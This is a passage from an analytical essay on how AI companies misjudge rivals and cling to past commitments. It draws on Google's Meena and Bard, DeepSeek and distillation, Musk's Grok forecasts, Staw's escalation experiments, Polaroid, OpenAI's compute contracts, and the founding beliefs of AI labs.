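Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which in their tests held more sensible conversations than any other chatbot they tried. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, worked on the project. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had written an internal memo called "Meena Eats the World", in which he predicted that the chatbot could replace Google's search engine. Executives refused to release Meena, citing the company's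 standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer and his colleague Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, that year but kept it from general use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two weeks later, employees at a Google staff meeting asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, according to CNBC. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that the company had similar technology but had to move more conservatively than a small start-up, because people trusted Google's answers and mistakes would hurt its reputation. Later in December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

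So Google didn't underrate the technology. One of its best-known engineers had described the threat to search in writing, and the company had built the product. Nor was Dean's fear of mistakes merely an excuse. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's first public rival to ChatGPT, called Bard, contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT had been making errors like that for months at little cost to OpenAI. (Some of the fall probably reflected a fear that Google was behind, and not the mistake itself.)

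Google's managers underestimated how many people would want a chatbot that was often wrong. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would attract in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million within five days. Since the people launching the product also underestimated demand, Google's mistake can't be put down to its position as a rival.

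Google's position probably did affect how long it waited to launch a chatbot, because a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for the advertisements beside Google's search results. As with the disk-drive makers, waiting made sense only while no one else was likely to launch. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020 but a poor one by late 2022, when OpenAI had been selling access to its language models for two years. The public accounts don't show how likely Google's leaders thought a launch was, so nobody can tell whether they overlooked the risk or knowingly took it.

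In December 2025 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that the company had messed up by investing too little in the technology and being too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things. Brin put more of the blame on judgment than Dean did. But he was speaking with hindsight, and the admission did him little harm because Google had recovered by then.

Google took about three years to recover. It merged Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis in 2023. In 2024 it paid Character.AI a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back. Its Gemini 3 model led many public rankings when it came out in November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. OpenAI's founders had expected Google's money, chips and researchers to matter a lot, and they did, though about seven years later than Musk's emails implied.

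OpenAI was now the leader, at least in consumer chatbots, and Altman did not dismiss Gemini as a leader with a blind spot might have. However, both companies raised the alarm only after their rival's product was publicly available and anyone could see how good it was, so their quick reactions aren't evidence that either had anticipated it.

### American developers on Chinese ones, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, at an event in Delhi, someone asked Altman whether an Indian team with $10 million could build a model to compete with OpenAI's. He said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training such models, but that it was their job to try anyway. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for R1's base model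 cost about $5.6 million. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

People soon recirculated Altman's remark as an example of a leader's arrogance. The comparison with DeepSeek is a little unfair to him, because its $5.6 million figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, and the company had spent far more than $10 million in all. Still, he had told a public audience that a small team shouldn't bother, and a fairly small team then got close to OpenAI.

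After R1, American developers gave much more cautious estimates of their lead. The month R1 was released, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American models seven to ten months older. Altman said OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years. In March OpenAI told the US government that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". In January 2026 Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind.

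These estimates agree well with outside measurements. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability index and measures how long Chinese developers took to match each level that American developers had reached. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Amodei's range starts at Epoch's average. If leaders generally underrate followers, he should have overestimated the lead, but he did so only slightly, if at all.

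Comparisons like Epoch's depend on when companies release their models. A developer with a stronger unreleased model could believe that its lead is longer than outsiders can measure, and that belief would come from private information rather than distortion.

It's also hard to say whether the American companies' position favors claiming a long lead or a short one. A long lead reassures investors, but a short one helps persuade the government to act. Amodei argued in his essay for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and OpenAI asked in its letter for friendlier copyright rules and protection from state laws. Both companies had something to gain from a rival that was close but still behind. The measurements also showed a close rival that was still behind, so the companies' interest in that judgment doesn't show that it was distorted.

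The companies' position may matter more in their explanations of how the Chinese caught up. Much of that argument concerns distillation, in which developers use a strong model's answers to train another, usually smaller one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can use it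 repeatedly.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official quantified its contribution.

Anthropic had taken something close to the official's view in February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that their apparent progress depended in significant part on what they had taken from American models, and so didn't prove that limits on chip sales had failed. Anthropic had an interest in this explanation because it had supported those limits and sells Claude. It may be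 right about the copying, but that interest also gives it a reason not to ask what else its rivals do well.

Anthropic's own figures only partly fit the distillation explanation. It attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, the company that had caused most of the alarm, and more than 13 million to MiniMax. These counts are weak evidence, since the Shanghai researchers thought about 5,000 answers were worth having and a company can collect from several American models at once. According to AsiaOne, however, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Nor is it limited to Chinese companies. Musk admitted in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to AI Law Wiki, and few people would say that distillation explains everything xAI has done.

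If distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen when American companies get better at blocking it, whereas if Chinese engineering is the main cause, blocking should make little difference. But the US government announced further limits on chip sales in November 2026, so if the gap now widens, it will be hard to tell whether the blocking or the chip limits caused it. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled examples. Only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models, and they have no obvious reason to publish the result.

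### Musk on Grok and Claude, 2026

Musk was leaving OpenAI when he judged it in 2018. By 2026 he owned a competitor, xAI, and was publicly comparing its Grok models with Anthropic's Claude, sometimes several times a season.

Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* described the model as reportedly a rival to Claude Opus. In August Musk shared a post about Grok 4.6, which had tied with Claude Opus 5 at 59 points on an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis that measures how well models use tools and complete multi-step tasks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reproduces the post. In mid-September he said that Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Opus 5.0, but not to 5.1, and still had problems with images and other media. On November 10 he wrote that the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 would be "not as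 good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK reported the remark under the headline *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

Musk's praise of Claude Opus 5.5 was frank for the owner of a competing product, but he risked little by it. A month earlier, he had confirmed that his own Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some of its work (Miranda, 2026, *Elon Musk dobla las manos*), so he was praising part of a product he sold. Anyone could also compare the two models once Grok 4.8 came out, so a false boast would have lasted a few days at most. Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning applies here, since it is hard to persuade yourself that your model is better when the scores are about to appear.

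His forecasts had no such check. In September he had said that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and that Grok 5 might beat everything then available. When asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work), he replied that AGI would come with Grok 5. *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the exchange. In November he predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

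That forecast runs until about February 10, 2027, so it can't be judged yet. Even if it comes true, xAI may not have caught up, because Musk compared a model he hadn't finished with one Anthropic was already selling. Between August and October, the Claude model he had to match went from Opus 5 to 5.1 to 5.5. In September he also ranked Fable above the Opus models that Grok was then matching, so Opus 5.5 was probably not the strongest model Anthropic offered. Musk's comparison left out what Anthropic would do next, which is a well-known blind spot among competitors and a convenient omission for someone with shareholders.

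A simpler explanation is that Musk knows what is planned for Grok 5 but doesn't know Anthropic's plans. Radzevick and Moore studied this same imbalance in knowledge. But a careful forecaster would presumably assume that the rival will keep improving at its usual rate, and Musk had been watching that rate all autumn.

### Leaders, challengers and four cases

These episodes give little support to the idea that leaders underrate followers and challengers overrate leaders. Musk overrated Google in 2018, as the idea predicts, but Brockman, who worked at the same company and saw the same evidence, thought OpenAI was doing fine. Google's managers were slow, but they had understood the technology before almost anyone. Altman's remark in Delhi fits the idea, but the American estimates after DeepSeek's release mostly don't. In 2026 Musk, again a challenger, judged the leader's current model soberly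 and probably underrated its next one.

Even if all four episodes had fit the idea, that would have been weak evidence. If each had an even chance of fitting by luck, all four would fit one time in 16, assuming they were independent. They may not be, since Musk is the main character in two of them. The episodes are also famous because somebody was very wrong or said something quotable, and executives who judged a competitor accurately probably got less attention.

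A different pattern fits the four cases somewhat better. These developers were fairly good at judging what a rival had, such as its chips, its researchers or the model it was selling, and worse at judging what it would do next. OpenAI's founders didn't foresee Google's caution, Google wasn't ready for OpenAI's launch, and Musk compared Grok 5 with a Claude model that Anthropic was likely to replace. This pattern doesn't depend on who is ahead or on any motive, because a rival's plans are harder to see than its products. But it was drawn from these same four cases, so they can't be used to test it. A test would need a list of forecasts about rivals written down before the results were known, including the unremarkable ones.

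## How past commitments hold beliefs in place

A developer knows its own plans far better than its rivals', but it is also committed to them. Once its leaders have signed contracts, picked a technical approach and told the public what to expect, they have a reason to keep believing that those choices were right. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied an extreme form of this, escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they were responsible for starting it.

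### Staw's experiment

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company with falling earnings. Some of them chose whether its consumer products or industrial products division would get $10 million for research and development. Staw then showed the students the next five years' results. Half learned that the funded division had done badly while the other had recovered, and half learned the opposite. The students could then split another $20 million between the two divisions.

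The rest of the students skipped the first decision. They read that an earlier finance chief had made it, saw the same results and divided the same $20 million. On average, the division that had received the first $10 million now got:

- about $13 million if the student had chosen it and it had done badly
- $9.4 million if someone else had chosen it and it had done badly
- $9.2 million if the student had chosen it and it had done well
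- $8.4 million if someone else had chosen it and it had done well

When a division was struggling, the students who had chosen to fund it gave it over $3 million more than the students who had inherited that choice. The division's need was a sensible reason to give it more money, but both groups had that reason, so it can't explain the difference. Staw thought the students who had made the choice were trying to prove that their first decision had been right.

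People's preferences could also explain the effect of responsibility. Students who picked a division presumably liked its prospects, while some of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other one. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that the effect largely disappeared once they accounted for which option people had initially preferred. Critics had made much the same objection to research on motivated reasoning.

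Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 people who did a Polish translation of Staw's task. Participants gave more money to whichever division had done well, no matter who had chosen it. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. Defending a choice in writing may be part of what commits people to it. If so, the original result applies better to an executive who has argued for a plan in public than to one who only approved it.

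FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which records attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists that failure and one mixed result. A more recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. By contrast, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more time or money. But many of those studies used hypothetical decisions. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which the same people showed the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse when they had to act.

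Escalation probably happens, but not reliably enough to assume it in a particular chief executive. Replacing her may not end it. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that people who took over a decision and felt a connection to the original decision maker also put more money into that person's failing program.

### When it makes sense to continue

Continuing with a disappointing project can be the right decision, because the money already spent may have bought something useful. Suppose a company has spent $6 billion on a data center that needs another $4 billion to finish, and it now expects the finished site to be worth only $5 billion. The project will lose $5 billion overall, but finishing it still gains $1 billion, so the company should finish unless a buyer offers more than $1 billion for the half-built site.

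This calculation leaves out the $6 billion already spent, but it includes the $5 billion, which is a forecast of the finished site's value. An executive who wants to turn down the $2 billion offer and finish the site only has to believe that the site will be worth a little over $6 billion. Past spending can therefore lead to a bad decision by changing her forecast, even if her arithmetic is correct.

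If a contract obliges the company to pay the remaining $4 billion whether or not it finishes the site, that payment should not affect the decision. Finishing then brings in $5 billion and selling brings in $2 billion, so the company should finish, even though it would not start the same site today. An outsider who sees a developer continuing with an expensive plan therefore needs to know how much of the plan it could cancel.

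### Polaroid

In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied how Polaroid, which made instant cameras, responded to digital photography. The company had grown rich by selling cameras at or below cost and making its money on film, and its managers held on to their belief in that approach.

Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research budget on digital imaging, according to Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Polaroid*. The group first tried to build a digital camera that printed its own pictures, which would have given Polaroid something like film to sell. The technology wasn't ready, so the engineers switched to a camera without a printer. By 1993 they had a working prototype that recorded about a million pixels, arguably the first of its kind for consumers.

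In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti describes how Polaroid's senior managers overruled engineers who thought digital cameras were the future of photography. The managers didn't see how to profit from a camera that used no film, so they had the engineers work on a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. One manager said of the money in photography that "none of it is in the hardware". Polaroid finally brought out its digital camera in 1996, priced at $3,000 to $5,000, and went bankrupt in 2001.

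A simpler explanation than escalation of commitment is that Polaroid's income kept confirming its managers' belief in film. In 1997 more than 90% of revenue still came from established products, while digital imaging had lost $120 million to $130 million. Escalation of commitment doesn't quite fit, because film was still succeeding when the managers chose it over digital cameras. Not all of the managers had an earlier decision to defend, either. Polaroid hired a new chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, from the toolmaker Black & Decker in 1995, and the belief in film survived his arrival.

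The managers may also have been partly right, since selling cameras without film could easily have been a worse business. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined half a century of Kodak's documents and found little sign of inertia. Kodak had invested heavily in digital research, sold several digital products and set up separate businesses for them from the 1980s onward, but it still went bankrupt in 2012. So Polaroid might have failed even if its managers had believed their engineers. Still, the managers had the prototype and continued to judge it by how much film it would sell.

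### What AI developers have committed to

AI developers' largest commitments are contracts for chips and data centers. OpenAI has agreed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026). Anthropic's deals total $517 billion, according to a figure from The Information cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Announced sums aren't always firm. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but this became a $30 billion stake in early 2026 (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026).

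A technical approach is a commitment too. The leading developers have built their products on large language models and hired thousands of people for their skill with these models. Someone who has spent ten years on a method has a lot to lose if it stops working, and her employer will usually ask her whether it still works.

Developers also choose whether to release a model openly, so that anyone can download and run it, or keep it on their own computers and sell access. A company can't take back a model it has released openly, but it can change its policy for the next one. OpenAI had kept its main language models closed since 2020. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1 openly, Sam Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release. The company released two open models that August but kept its best ones closed.

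A dated public forecast can be embarrassing to withdraw. Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code is a well-known example of such a forecast. Someone who has made one may be tempted to defend it by reinterpreting it.

### OpenAI's computing contracts

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending by 2030 and more than $280 billion of revenue that year. Some of the reduction came from counting fewer years, but OpenAI presented the new figure as a more moderate plan.

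By July the plan was growing again. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes the increase as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge while developers compete for computing power. Rochefort (2026), in *OpenAI flambe*, reports that it caused some unease inside the company. A company presentation from the same month gave a higher figure of $856 billion for 2026 through 2030 and included a forecast of $350 billion in revenue in 2030. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the presentation counted "computing power and infrastructure", which may be a broader category than OpenAI used in February.

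OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026, so reaching its forecast of $350 billion in 2030 would take growth of about 77% a year. Revenue has grown faster than that so far, rising from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). However, growth usually slows as a company gets larger. At 50% a year, revenue would reach 36 × 1.5⁴ ≈ $182 billion in 2030, about half the forecast.

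Nobody can show in 2026 which rate is right, and the contracts give OpenAI's leaders a strong reason to prefer the higher one. Spending $856 billion over five years averages $171 billion a year, or nearly all of the revenue in the 50% case. Investors and suppliers accept the spending because of the forecast, and the forecast assumes that OpenAI will have the computing power the contracts provide, so an executive who doubted either the forecast or the contracts would have to reconsider both.

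Still, OpenAI wasn't escalating in Staw's sense when it raised the plan in July, because its business was doing well. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters. The bad news came later. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's expectations. Annualized revenue scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than the year's actual revenue. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had forecast, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026).

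OpenAI responded that it was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. That may well be true, but it could have said so whatever its sales had been. It had already reduced the amount it was trying to raise and the valuation it was asking for, so its leaders were adjusting their plans. With about $130 billion on its balance sheet, it didn't have to decide about the contracts right away. Two months of flat sales are too little evidence to discredit a forecast for 2030 or to show whether OpenAI's leaders would give it up.

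### Meta after Llama 4

Meta had committed itself to open release more publicly than any other large American developer. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that open models would be good for developers, Meta and the world. In April 2025 the company released two models from its Llama 4 family, and many users found them disappointing. Meta had also promoted a high ranking on a popular comparison site, but had earned it with a different version from the one it released. It postponed the family's largest model, Behemoth.

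Zuckerberg brought in new people to run the team, rather than defending it and giving it more money as escalation of commitment would predict. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Meta kept it closed.

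Whether Meta escaped its past commitments depends on how one describes them. Zuckerberg largely dropped his commitment to Llama, its team and open release within a year or so, but he greatly increased his commitment to building a leading language model after a failure. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. Almost any response to failure can be described as either escalation or a change of course, so anyone testing for escalation has to define the commitment beforehand.

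Several things made the change easier for Meta than it would be for OpenAI. Anyone could test Llama 4, so its weakness was hard to explain away. Advertising funded the company, and Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the shareholder votes. He had also made his commitment to open release conditional, saying in a 2024 interview that Meta would stop publishing its models if a change in their abilities made publishing them irresponsible.

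Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013, disagreed with the part of the plan that Meta kept. He thought language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as the largest language models have from text. He wanted to train systems on video and other sensory data, so they would learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build such systems. It raised about $1 billion the following March.

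His job at Meta doesn't seem to have created this view. He set it out in a long paper in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and kept repeating it while the company spent billions on language models. It didn't change noticeably when he left, which counts against the idea that he had been adjusting it to suit Meta.

But LeCun had commitments of his own. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. LeCun kept his general conclusion, and can reply that answering correctly in words isn't the same as understanding the physics. That may be fair, but one would also expect it from someone who had spent years on a different method. He now also runs a company whose value depends on language models reaching a limit.

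### Telling conviction from commitment

This spending may instead reflect sincere belief based on private evidence. An executive who sees customers waiting for capacity, or an unreleased model's test results, has a good reason to order more chips, but she can't fully share it. In September 2026 an unnamed person familiar with the figures said OpenAI was still very short of computing power, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. In 2017, when OpenAI's founders had no contracts like these to defend, they were already convinced that computing power would decide the race.

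Other companies' money supports this reading less than it seems to. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and cited surging demand. But Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips to OpenAI, so some of their investment will come back to them as sales. Anthropic's $517 billion is somewhat better evidence, because its leaders have different customers and sales figures and still decided to buy on a similar scale. But both companies could be sincere and still build too much, as the telecommunications companies may have done in the 1990s.

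A company can also have good evidence for a belief when it signs a contract, then hold on to the belief because of the contract after the evidence no longer supports it. The amount spent is not evidence of whether this has happened, but the company's actions after bad news are more informative.

One could repeat Staw's comparison inside a company by asking the executives who negotiated the contracts and those who arrived later to forecast 2030 revenue from the same sales data. Consistently higher forecasts from the negotiators would suggest commitment, though they may have negotiated the contracts because they were already more optimistic. Asking both groups again after a bad quarter would help, because one could then compare how much each group changed its forecast instead of where it started.

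Outsiders can't run that test, but they can watch new contracts, which show a company's current beliefs better than old ones do. If OpenAI's leaders keep predicting $350 billion but stop ordering capacity they could still afford, they have probably become less confident than they sound. Outsiders can also watch how the forecast is revised. Someone following the evidence should lower a long-range forecast at least a little when sales fall 20% short, unless she has also learned something encouraging. If the forecast stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing, existing contracts are a more likely explanation than the evidence.

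The clearest evidence would be an advance statement from OpenAI of what sales figure would lead it to cut its plan, but it hasn't published one. The prospectus for its planned share sale should at least show how much of the $750 billion it has to pay regardless of how much its customers spend.

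## Founding beliefs, hiring and departures

Like contracts, people's idea of what kind of company they work for can keep a belief going, because it affects which evidence they notice. Management researchers call this idea organizational identity, meaning what insiders and outsiders see as central to an organization.

Mary Tripsas, one of the two researchers behind the Polaroid study, followed a start-up through its entire life to see how identity affects a company's response to new technology. In *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* (2009), she found that employees, who thought of the company as a photography business, noticed and interpreted news in ways that fitted that idea. According to strategy+business' *The Role of Identity in Organizational Evolution*, the company nearly missed a chance to expand into digital storage of all kinds,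 went through a painful change of identity, and was eventually bought by a much larger competitor.

A device that holds photographs can hold any other file, so the new market probably required little that the company couldn't already do. But someone who thinks she works in photography will read closely about a new camera and skim news about office storage. Tripsas found that deliberately changing the company's identity was also difficult, because the old one had become part of its routines and of what outsiders expected from it.

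One company can't show how common this is, and small firms are often sensible to ignore opportunities outside their field. But at several AI developers, the company's identity includes a moral claim. Their founders believed that very powerful AI was coming whatever any one company did, and that the outcome would be better if they helped build it.

### The belief in being the safer developer

When OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might arrive, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Fortune (2015) took this as a sign of concern that commercial interests were guiding AI research at companies such as Google and Facebook. The announcement promised that the nonprofit would encourage its researchers to publish and would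 share any patents with the world. Altman had earlier proposed to Musk in private that someone other than Google should develop AI first, arguing that it was coming anyway. The announcement didn't include that argument.

On an early mission page, OpenAI said it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, design or training data, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. The mission page had made an exception for safety but not for competition. An employee who saw OpenAI as the responsible developer could focus on the safety reason and conclude that the company hadn't changed.

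Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they did so because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and they weren't confident it would go well. It concedes that almost everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". In January 2026 Anthropic published a description of the character it wants Claude to have. There, Anthropic called building a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" and argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

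Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When he introduced the company in July, he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

Each group of founders considered another developer less trustworthy. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, Anthropic's had left OpenAI after disagreeing about its direction, and Musk complained that OpenAI had become closed and driven by profit. Only one of their companies can be the safest, but each group could be right that its own company is safer than whichever one would take its place.

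### Conclusions that are hard to accept

An employee who believes AI is dangerous but builds it anyway would lose much of her justification if she concluded that her company was no more careful than its rivals, that it was speeding up the race, or that governments could stop the race by treaty. She will probably demand stronger evidence for these conclusions than for their opposites.

It would also be awkward for her to conclude that AI isn't dangerous, because then nobody would need an especially careful developer. So the founding belief favors thinking that AI in general is dangerous and rivals are careless, but that the company's own models are under control.

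In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and treated the remark as evidence that the directors were unfit. On a literal reading, the directors had a point, because an institution that puts a good outcome for all above its own interest must be willing to close in some circumstances.

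They also had ordinary reasons to sign. The board had barely explained its decision, their colleagues were signing, and many of them expected to sell shares soon at an $86 billion valuation. The letter shows how unwelcome the conclusion was, but not how much of that came from identity rather than money.

### The case that the belief is true

One company's decision to stay out wouldn't stop its rivals. Google was working on AI before OpenAI, and Chinese developers are now only months behind the American ones. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models and set an example. Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, and by the following May OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable ones. By its own account, Anthropic also gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT when it trained the first version of Claude in spring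 2022 and chose not to release it then.

Joining the race can still do harm if it makes the other companies hurry. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a company stays out. If it joins, it has a one in four chance of building the system that matters, and its own system would carry a risk of only 4%. The overall risk then depends on what happens to everyone else's:

- if competition raises the rivals' risk to 11%: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 11 = 9.25%, so joining helps
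- if competition raises the rivals' risk to 13%: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 13 = 10.75%, so joining hurts

Joining has no net effect on risk if the rivals' risk rises to 12%. If the company isn't safer than its rivals, any rise makes joining harmful. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The people with the most information about the real numbers work at the company and have the most reason to prefer a favorable answer.

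In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the statement didn't discuss incentives. He thought the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that anyone who claimed they would resist it had to explain how. He also noted that the statement didn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other developers, which the calculation above depends on. His criticism shows only that Anthropic hadn't yet made the case for its belief, not that the belief is false.

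### Experiments with assigned roles

Employees may join a developer because they already hold its founding belief, or they may acquire it on the job. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments on whether a role by itself can change what someone believes.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment in which pairs of students read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case where a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had the same file. Before negotiating a settlement, each student predicted how much a judge who had read the file had awarded. Students earned a bonus for predicting within $5,000 of the award, and the other side never saw their predictions, so they had no reason to bluff.

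In the first experiment, students playing plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than those playing defendants did, a gap nearly half the size of the judge's actual award of $30,560. The two sides also disagreed by $17,709 about what would be fair. A second experiment varied when the students learned their roles. Of the pairs who learned them before reading the file, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who learned them afterward. The two sides' predictions differed only in the first group. These figures come from McAdams (1998), a review of economics experiments on law.

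The role therefore seems to have affected how the students interpreted the evidence more than how they used conclusions they had already reached. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. If the same is true at AI companies, a researcher who studied the dangers of AI before joining one should be less swayed by her role than a graduate who first reads about those dangers as an employee.

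Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy by having 98 business students negotiate the same case and asking half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's position first. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs that settled rose from 65% to 96%.

Telling people about the bias had made no difference in the researchers' earlier work. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. An AI company that teaches its staff about motivated reasoning may therefore help them spot it in competitors but not in themselves. Asking staff to write down the best case against their own model would probably help more.

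The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the role-timing experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one statistical analysis pointed to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, partly because the students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the difference in settlement rates.

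Practicing lawyers also make self-serving judgments of fairness, according to earlier research cited by Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 law students to represent one side of an injury case. But a lawyer's job is to argue for one side, and the students kept their roles only for the experiment. An AI researcher keeps her role for years and has far more at stake, though she also finds out much more often whether she was wrong.

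### Who joins, who rises and who leaves

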